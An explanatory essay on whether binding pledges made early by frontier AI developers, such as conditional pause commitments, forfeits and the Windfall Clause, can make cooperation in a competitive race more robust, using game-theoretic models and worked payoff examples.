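# Early commitments among AI developers: can binding pledges made in advance make later cooperation more robust?

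## What is an early commitment, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An early commitment is a promise about future conduct, made before the situation it covers arises. In artificial intelligence (AI), these promises would come mostly from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. A developer might promise to stop training more powerful models for six months if its systems begin to do most of the research needed to build their successors, provided its main rivals stop too. It might also promise to test every model for certain dangers before release, or to give away a share of its profits if they become enormous.

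People propose early commitments because of competition. Developers may all prefer a more careful pace, but each may fear slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that AI progress could speed up sharply and that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from slowing down by itself.

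### The race as a two-player game

Social scientists call this a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines it as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it does better by defecting, or acting against the joint interest for its own gain. Here, cooperating means spending enough on safety and security and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that is too risky. Developers who cooperate in this way still compete on everything else.

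Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each developer, all things considered.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, care earns A 3 and rushing earns it 4, so A rushes. If A expects B to rush, care earns A 0 and rushing earns it 1, so A still rushes. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of the problem in game theory.

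Trust doesn't solve their problem. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from being careful and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from rushing. Rushing is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, so A would rush even if it were certain that B would be careful.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes about a similar table. That paper disputes the order itself, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and provokes rivals into racing too, so it may not benefit even the racer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which deals with states competing to build superintelligence, cites two earlier works that instead describe the race as a trust dilemma. The game above becomes a trust dilemma if the payoff for rushing alone falls from 4 to 2. A developer that expects the other to take care then prefers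 to take care too (3 against 2), while one that expects the other to rush still prefers to rush (1 against 0). Mutual care and mutual rushing are then both stable, and which one results depends on what the developers expect of each other.

Which game the developers are in may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed, anywhere from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk generally grows with the gap. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone) is racing. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means deliberately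 slowing AI progress without stopping it. Both are possible in between. The model counts only the firms' lost profits, so companies that also cared about harm to the public would pace more readily.

Nobody has measured that risk well enough to say which case applies. The payoff of 4 is therefore a pessimistic assumption, and it also assumes that getting there first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can often copy a leader's research cheaply. Still, a promise that works in the harder game should work in the easier one. The pressures on the real companies are also strong. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, and that there are fears in the US that slowing alone would hand the lead to China.

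Some collective action problems are best left unsolved, such as a price war, which hurts the companies in it but helps their customers. A race to cut corners on safety is different because much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of failure. Those forces are weaker in AI, which is why so much attention has gone to what developers might promise one another.

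### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a promise that narrows the promiser's later choices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" commitments, which remove an option altogether, as when an invading army burns its own boats, from "soft" commitments, which attach a penalty to an option. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the promiser will follow through. A commitment is binding when breaking it brings a penalty that the promiser cannot cancel.

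By this standard, much of what AI companies said about slowing down in 2026 was not a commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that summer, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". This is a forecast, so OpenAI could go on at full speed for years without breaking its word. The remark may well be a sign of growing support for a slowdown, as Axios reported.

Anthropic had gone a step further in June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that if there were systems for checking on rivals, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", so long as other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a conditional statement of intent. Rivals can learn something useful from it about how Anthropic sees its interests, but the company could change its mind without breaking a promise.

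"Pacing the Frontier" is a request for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. The blogger thezvi strongly endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but described it as preparation for later coordination, not a call to change the pace now. A signatory could therefore keep training bigger models without contradicting the statement. The statement may still help, since cooperation often cannot start until the parties know that they share a concern, as Askell and colleagues argue.

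Company policies are harder to classify. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Until February 2026, it included a promise to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic then dropped the promise, citing the collective action problem. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had always contained an escape clause, which many readers had missed, and that some people lost trust in the company's word as a result. Because changing course damaged trust, the old promise was more than a statement of intent. But Anthropic could rewrite the rule on its own authority, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have been unwise to rely on it.

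### Three ways in which commitments differ

A unilateral commitment holds whatever others do, while a conditional one takes effect only if named others do the same or a stated event occurs. In the game, if A promises unilaterally to be careful, B still gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful, so B rushes and A gets 0. A promise to be careful only if B is careful avoids that result, provided A can see what B does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* explains that conditional promises are harder to construct because the promiser has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Anthropic's current policy contains both kinds. The company will maintain some safeguards regardless of what others do, and will adopt stronger ones when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

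Commitments also differ in what holds the promiser to them. Some rely on the company's reputation, which a breach would damage. That damage can be real, but it is hard to predict, and the company can always argue that it kept the spirit of the promise. Others are legally binding, so a court or regulator decides whether there was a breach and what the penalty is. Reputation and law can also work together. Askell and colleagues compare American self-regulation schemes for nuclear power and chemicals. The nuclear scheme has generally had the better record, perhaps because a government regulator backed it and could impose real sanctions.

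Commitments also differ in timing. Developers can make a promise while the outcome of the race is open, or wait until one of them is clearly ahead and knows what it would give up by holding back. OpenAI made an early promise in its 2018 charter, when nobody could say who would first build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do). The company committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building such AI before OpenAI did. The promise is conditional on an event and rests on OpenAI's reputation.

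### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that raise a company's incentive to cooperate. One is the probability p from the calculation above, and the other four are the payoffs in the table. The examples come mostly from *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper.

| Factor | Place in the game | Change that helps | Example |
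|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance that the rival is careful | Raise it | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | 3, when both are careful | Raise it | Common standards prevent accidents and misuse |
| Low exposure | 0, for being careful alone | Raise it | Under EU rules on lead solder, firms that ignored the rules could not sell there, so compliant firms lost little to them |
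| Low advantage | 4, for rushing alone | Lower it | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits few devices |
| Shared downside | 1, when both rush | Lower it | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies set up and paid for their own inspectorate |

Mutual care can last only if its payoff is at least as high as the payoff from rushing alone, so either the 3 has to rise or the 4 has to fall. Until then, no amount of trust is enough. After that, the remaining payoffs determine how much trust the players need. If the 4 is cut to 2, A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. If the payoff from being careful alone also rises from 0 to 0.5, a one-in-three chance that B will be careful is enough.

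Fear of a shared disaster does not reliably make developers careful. Suppose mutual rushing is worth −1 and the rest of the original table stays the same. A developer whose rival rushes now does better to be careful (0 against −1), but one whose rival is careful still does better to rush (4 against 3). Each hopes the other will give way, and the more it trusts the other to be careful, the more tempting rushing becomes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that trust can have this reverse effect in games of this type. Fear is a better deterrent if one reckless company is enough to cause the disaster for everybody, because that also lowers the payoff of 4 for rushing against a careful rival. Fudenberg and Koh make this assumption in their model, where the risk depends only on the leading firm.

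Real races are more complicated than the table. Companies can take more or less care, can cut corners without meaning to, and may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

### What "more robust" means

Cooperation is robust if it survives a change in which company is ahead, new information and a strong temptation to defect. If companies agree while they are evenly matched, well informed about one another and under little temptation to defect, their agreement is weak evidence of how they will behave later.

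There is some experimental evidence on changes of position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. The experiment found no difference in caution between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although the researchers had expected more caution at 90%. Players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The second result is less certain, because among pairs who had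 both just played safe it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Neither result was among the hypotheses registered in advance. People playing a short game are not companies, but a company that makes a pledge while leading could see it very differently after falling behind.

New information can upset cooperation. Developers may learn that the danger is smaller than they feared. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this can move them from a region where pacing is possible to one where they can only race. A developer may also discover that a rival has been hiding its progress. The same model covers firms that keep new capabilities in-house before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the more attractive it becomes to abandon cooperation.

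Temptation is the hardest of the three to plan for, because it may grow. If the value of rushing alone rose from 4 to 10, the gain from defecting would rise from 1 to 7, and a penalty that was large enough before would no longer deter anyone. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. Developers can also abandon promises before the temptation arrives. When Anthropic explained why it had abandoned its promise to pause, it described the danger of stopping while less careful rivals continued, and added that this situation had not yet arisen.

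## Why promise before anyone knows who will lead?

If the temptation to defect grows as a race goes on, the best time to promise may be before anyone feels it. The case for promising early rests on three claims. Developers that don't know who will win should accept fairer terms than a developer that expects to win. Promising to share an enormous prize is a small sacrifice while the prize is still unlikely. And because developers can foresee that the winner will want to keep everything, they can bind themselves before they know who will win.

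### Choosing rules without knowing whom they will help

The claim about fairness comes from the economics of constitutions. In Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter from a 1962 book, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider a group choosing the rules for all its later decisions. No member can predict whether they will be on the winning or losing side of a particular decision. Each expects to be on both sides at times, so self-interest alone leads each to prefer rules that work well for the average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare the members to players discussing the rules of a game before play begins.

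This argument is attractive for companies because it doesn't require anyone to be generous, but it does require rough equality among the parties. Buchanan and Tullock write that members of a dominant group, acting on economic motives alone, would never choose rules that gave weaker groups an equal part in government. They think the argument can still hold when groups differ greatly, as long as people can move between them. For AI developers, this suggests that the size of today's lead matters less than whether others could overtake the leader.

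The political scientist Oran Young studies how countries set up international institutions. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, Young (1991) distinguishes a "veil of uncertainty" from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Behind Rawls's veil, people do not know their own roles in society. Behind the veil of uncertainty, they know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. For example, OpenAI knows how much computing power it has, but it can't be sure what a profit-sharing rule would cost it in 2035.

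Models of environmental treaties give some support to making promises before anyone knows who will lead. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) report that Na and Shin (1998) showed how a veil of uncertainty can help a treaty that no outside authority enforces. Later papers also found that learning more can hinder such treaties. These results are theoretical and don't come from observing how countries behaved.

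### Two rivals and a prize of 100

Suppose two equally matched developers, A and B, race for a prize worth 100. Racing at full speed carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects ½ × 80% × 100 = 40.

Now suppose they agree that the winner will give 30 to the loser. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 100 to 40, so both have less reason to cut corners, and the risk of disaster falls to 5%. Each now expects 95% × (½ × 70 + ½ × 30) = 47.5, and both sign. Each developer is as likely to receive the payment as to make it, so the payment cancels out and the whole gain comes from the lower risk.

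Then A pulls ahead and becomes certain to win, although B is close enough that racing on would still carry a 20% risk. If A keeps the promise, it expects 95% × 70 = 66.5. If it races on and keeps the whole prize, it expects 80% × 100 = 80. A would therefore refuse to sign if it had not already done so, and would break a promise that was not binding. A forfeit worth more than 13.5 would be enough to make A keep the promise.

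This works even if A is only partly uncertain about who will win. If A puts its own chance of winning at p, it expects 95% × (70p + 30(1 − p)) from signing and 80p from refusing, so it should sign as long as p is below about 68%. That limit depends on how much the deal reduces the risk. If sharing cut the risk only to 15%, A would refuse once p passed about 55%.

A and B could also make a deal late, but on worse terms for B. Once A is sure to win, it would still pay B up to about 15.8 to bring the risk down to 5%, roughly half of what B could have had by settling earlier. This assumes the smaller payment would still make B careful.

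Economists call A's change of heart time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) brought the problem to the centre of economic policy. A government might promise low taxes on new factories, then find that it gains by taxing them once companies have built them. Companies that expect this will build fewer factories, so a government that can't bind itself ends up worse off. In the same way, if B expects A to break its word, B has no reason to take more care now, and both developers are back at 40. To avoid this, they need to set up the forfeit while both still want it.

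### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal for sharing the prize. AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits became larger than any in history. Profits would count as a windfall if they reached roughly 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The money would go to good causes, not to the losing developers as in the example above.

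The main aim was to spread the benefits of AI. If AI replaced most human work, the profits could go largely to the shareholders of a few companies. Donations could support people who lost their jobs, reduce inequality within and between countries, and limit the political power that comes with extreme wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues also give companies selfish reasons to sign. A signatory might win goodwill, find it easier to hire researchers who care about social responsibility, and face less risk that governments would tax it heavily or seize its assets.

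They offer these brackets as an illustration.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. A company with profits of 2% of gross world product would donate nothing from the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9% and 20% of the last 1%. Its total donation would be 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of its profits. The total rises smoothly, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The small payments due below the 1% mark would give everyone practice in donating and make it harder for a company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound. In 2018 Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing.

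O'Keefe and colleagues also try to close the obvious loopholes. For example, the contract would count the profits of subsidiaries, so that a company could not move its windfall to a subsidiary that had not signed. They argue that American company law permits such a promise, partly because its expected cost at the time of signing is low.

To show how low the expected cost is today, they imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 on. Under the illustrative brackets, it would owe about $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10% a year and multiply the total by the 1% chance, which gives about $650 million. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away in cash that year.

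The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If the company had a 25% chance of the windfall and the same payments began in ten years, the same method would give a cost of about $425 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking", because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign.

Winners sometimes offer to share without an earlier promise. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Political pressure may therefore partly substitute for a contract, but in this case the company chose the amount and the timing, and the welfare money was never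 paid.

### A model of the race

The Windfall Clause was a proposal about fairness. To see whether sharing profits would also make a race safer, we can start with a model of how racing makes developers careless, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

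A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety, so a team gains little by cutting them.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know.

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.
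- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take bigger risks.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is not worth doing if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

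With full information, a leader can be certain of winning and still be reckless. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, because any more care would tempt the runner-up to overtake.

Setting μ to 1.5 in the formulas gives these risks of disaster.

| | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
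| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams generally increase it, although they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Public knowledge of capabilities can be better or worse than private knowledge, depending on enmity and μ, but Armstrong and colleagues find that, surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is a second reason to settle terms early, before the teams find out where they stand. It also complicates the advice that developers should be open with one another, because telling rivals how close behind they are may make the race more dangerous, even though telling them how much you spend on safety may build trust.

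### What sharing the prize does to the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing promise to this model, under which the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Companies may value donated money less than money they keep, so each unit donated is worth 1 − d to them. The paper calls d "donation enmity". If d is 0.4, a donated prize is worth 60% as much to a company as one it keeps.

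A successful winner now gets 1 − τd instead of 1. When companies choose safety levels, their effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If they pledge the whole prize (τ = 1), enmity falls to zero. The winner and losers then benefit equally from a successful project, so no company gains by overtaking another, and every company chooses full safety.

#### Before a leader emerges

Before anyone knows who will lead, each company compares 1 − d, its payoff from a full pledge, with its expected payoff from racing. In the paper's main example, two companies (with μ = 2 and e = 0.5) will learn each other's capabilities once the race begins. Racing carries a 23% risk of disaster and gives each company an expected payoff of 0.58. Both therefore gain from pledging everything if they value a donated prize at least 58% as much as one they keep.

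More dangerous races make the pledge more attractive. With five companies instead of two, racing is worth only 0.33, so they should sign even if they value a donated prize a third as much as one they keep. They would then prefer a rival's victory, worth 0.5, to winning and donating the prize, but they would still sign because the pledge removes the risk of disaster.

#### After a leader emerges

Once capabilities are known, the leader compares the pledge with its own prospects, not the average company's. The table uses d = 0.4. The last two columns show the smallest pledge that would make the leader fully safe, which Bova and colleagues prove is also the best pledge for the leader.

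| Leader's safety without a pledge | Its payoff without a pledge | Its payoff from a full pledge | Smallest pledge that gives full safety | Its payoff from that pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 87% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 63% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 16% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | None needed | 1.00 |

Bova and colleagues show that some late pledge benefits everyone whenever the leader is not already fully safe and d is no more than 0.5. They infer that companies that signed early would have no incentive to leave, though the leader might want to renegotiate. But their formulas support only a weaker conclusion. A leader that could get 0.9 by continuing to race would prefer no pledge to a full pledge that gives it 0.6, even though it would willingly sign a new pledge of 16%.

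How often the leader would want to leave the pledge depends on the race. In the two-company example with d at 0.4, it would want to leave about 72% of the time. In 56% of races, the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe without a pledge, so the public would lose the donations but no safety. In another 16% of races, the leader would leave and run a real risk of disaster. With five companies, μ = 1 and e = 1, the race is much closer and more hostile, and the leader would want to leave only about 1% of the time. An early pledge therefore needs the least enforcement in the races where it improves safety the most.

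#### The assumptions behind the result

The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects a company from being bound alone, but it also gives every company a veto. Buchanan and Tullock warn that when a group needs unanimous consent, each member can hold out for a larger share, and that bargaining may take much more time and effort as the group grows.

The model also assumes that the winner will pay, though Bova and colleagues note that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their calculation shows why developers would want a way to bind themselves but doesn't provide one.

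The size of the pledge also matters a great deal. Under the brackets in the original Windfall Clause, a company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would donate about 10% of those profits. In the two-company example with d at 0.4, a 10% pledge lowers the risk of disaster only from 23% to 22% and leaves the companies very slightly worse off than no pledge. A clause designed to make the race safer would have to require far larger donations than one designed to spread the benefits.

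Finally, the winner has to be able to share the prize. If a company's leaders mainly want to be first, or to decide how the technology is used, donating the profits would leave much of their motive intact. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all companies equally and that safety depends only on how much speed a company is willing to give up. But a real developer could have a huge lead, take every precaution it knew of and still cause a disaster.

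### Are developers still uncertain enough?

In the example with a prize of 100, a developer should sign if it thinks its chance of winning is below 68%. If A and B each think they have a 70% chance, both will refuse, although they can't both be right. Overconfidence could therefore prevent a deal even when the developers are evenly matched.

Outsiders can't see these private estimates, but there are some clues. Several companies still train models near the frontier, so it's unlikely that more than one has good grounds to think it will probably win. Anthropic has warned that whoever kept going during a pause could take the lead, which suggests that it also regards the race as open. Companies that are well behind should find it easy to promise a share of a prize they don't expect to win.

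Developers know more than they once did. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to reality, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Today's developers can measure their own models and test the ones that rivals release, but they still know little about models that rivals haven't released.

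The claim that a promise costs little has become less plausible. It assumed that a windfall was unlikely, but with so much of the American stock market tied to AI, many investors are evidently counting on large profits. A developer that shares their optimism would see a serious profit-sharing pledge as a real sacrifice. Signatures would therefore be harder to get, but more convincing as a sign of good faith. The argument about fairness remains stronger because it requires only that developers don't know who will win.

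Uncertainty about who will lead could end quickly. If AI systems begin to do most of the research that produces their successors, a small lead might become decisive within months. Waiting until the rules are easier to write would reduce the danger of committing to the wrong ones, but it would also give one company time to discover that it no longer needs a deal, and the others might not find out until it refused to sign.

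## How can a promise that depends on others change what rivals do?

In the two-player game, each developer receives 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. A promise to be careful changes nothing in this game unless a developer would lose something by breaking it. Sometimes the prospect of dealing with the same rival again is enough to deter a developer from breaking its promise.

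### When the rivals will meet again

Suppose A and B play the game every year, with no final year. Both are careful until one of them rushes, after which both rush for good. Whether this keeps them careful depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a developer values a point next year compared with a point now. Staying careful earns 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Rushing earns 4 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good if δ is 1/3 or more, so even fairly impatient developers could both stay careful without a contract.

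But δ also has to reflect the chance that the race will end before next year. If a developer values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's but sees a 70% chance that the race will be over by then, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it rushes.

The problem is worse if A can win the race for good by rushing once. B then never gets to retaliate, and A collects 4 a year instead of 3. Patience doesn't help, because 4 a year is worth more than 3 a year at any discount factor.

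A large lead can have a similar effect. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a technology race between two countries in which the leader could pay the laggard to stay out. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Stafford and Trager find that sharing some discoveries can work where money fails, because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to start racing again.

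Developers could also turn a single exchange into a repeated one by splitting one big promise into many small ones. In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first, but if they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. Two developers could likewise agree to a six-month pause one week at a time. This works only if a week's head start is not decisive.

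Even patient developers may end up rushing, because infinitely repeated games have many equilibrium outcomes and rushing every year is one of them. Game theorists call this result the "folk theorem", as Rasmusen (1992) explains in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*. And if everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Both rush in the last round because they have no future cooperation left to protect, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, shows that players who can commit themselves in advance can do better in finitely repeated games of this kind.

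### Adding a forfeit

Schelling's essay is the classic account of how people gain by giving up options. For example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A house priced at $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, so the buyer would walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

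The same device can support a promise. Schelling points out that corporations have a "right" to be sued. A company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because nobody could enforce its promises.

Suppose both developers have promised to be careful, and a developer that rushes has a probability p of being caught and having to forfeit f. Rushing now earns, on average, 4 − pf against a careful rival and 1 − pf against a rushing one, while being careful still earns 3 and 0, respectively. Being careful is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, once p × f exceeds 1.

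If the chance of being caught is 0.25, the forfeit must be more than 4, which is the entire payoff from rushing alone. If the chance is 0.8, a forfeit above 1.25 is enough, so better checks on rivals allow smaller forfeits. If the payoff from rushing alone later rose to 10, the chance of being caught multiplied by the forfeit would have to exceed 7. A developer with a 0.25 chance of being caught would then need to face a forfeit above 28.

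Who receives the money also matters. Schelling notes that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Two developers that owed their forfeits to each other could cancel both debts if they later decided to race. Schelling's solution is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

### Signing only if the other signs

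A forfeit that applied only to A would have the usual weakness of a unilateral promise, so A needs a pledge that takes effect only if B also signs. If the forfeit is large enough to work, the choice of whether to sign looks like this.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3 each | 1 each |
| **A does not sign** | 1 each | 1 each |

If B signs, A gains 2 by signing. If B doesn't, A has lost nothing, because it is as free to rush as before.

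Signing still carries some risk, because B might sign, cheat and escape detection, leaving A with 0. A weak forfeit can also be worse than none. If p × f is only 0.5, both signatories still rush and each expects a payoff of 0.5, so they would have done better not to sign.

The condition needs careful wording. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Promises to match can also go wrong. If A and B each promise to be exactly as careful as the other, they keep their word even if both rush.

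The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on its later actions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, where each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate even though they play only once. The equivalent for an AI developer is to promise to take care if its rival has signed the same pledge.

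Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result. In any game where two players each have a finite number of options, a suitable set of voluntary conditional commitments lets them reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In the developers' game that minimum is 1, since either can guarantee it by rushing, so the developers can reach the outcome of 3 each.

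The theorem also allows lopsided deals. The developers could toss a coin to decide whether both are careful or only B is, which would give A 3.5 and B 1.5 on average. The theorem doesn't determine which deal they will choose, though Kalai and colleagues think that parties who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to settle on the same contract. The proof assumes that each player's commitment device can respond to the other's, and Kalai and colleagues describe these devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. Real developers also keep secrets, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to cover this by letting players reveal private information conditionally too.

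### Offers that grow with other offers

Precautions come in degrees, so a developer may want to promise to do more as its rivals do more. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose a way to combine such promises between countries. Each country passes a law that sets the least it will do for any given level of effort by the others, and this minimum can't fall as the others do more. A calculation then finds the highest levels of action that fit all the promises, and those levels become binding.

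For example, country A passes a law offering to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a law offering to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. If A cuts 10 and the others cut 8 each, the total is 34 and every condition holds. All four laws would also allow every country to cut nothing, but the rule always selects the largest combination of cuts that fits the laws. This removes the ambiguity that arises when two countries each promise to match the other.

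Country A can legislate first without having to act alone. The others need only pass laws that use comparable measures, without negotiating a treaty with it. AI developers could make similar offers about, say, the share of their computing power they devote to safety research.

The evidence that this works is mostly theoretical. When Heitzig and colleagues tested the mechanism with learning algorithms in a simple game, the algorithms did significantly better than without it but didn't reach the equilibrium that the theory predicts. Results in a fuller model of the climate and economy were mixed. All the simulations assumed that countries keep their commitments, so the mechanism needs something like a forfeit to enforce them. Heitzig and colleagues also note that countries that already act unconditionally have less left to offer. A developer that adopts every safeguard on its own would have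 the same problem.

### Thresholds

A pledge among many parties can be set to take effect only once enough of them have signed. A 2023 open letter that had no such threshold illustrates the case for one. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced technology, called on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, according to Lawfare because none could be confident the others would follow.

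An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that must build a dike to stop a flood. A person who helps while the others stay home loses 100. If everyone helps, each gains 900, but a person who stays home while the others build the dike gains 950. People may therefore choose not to help because they fear their work will be wasted or because they hope to benefit from everyone else's.

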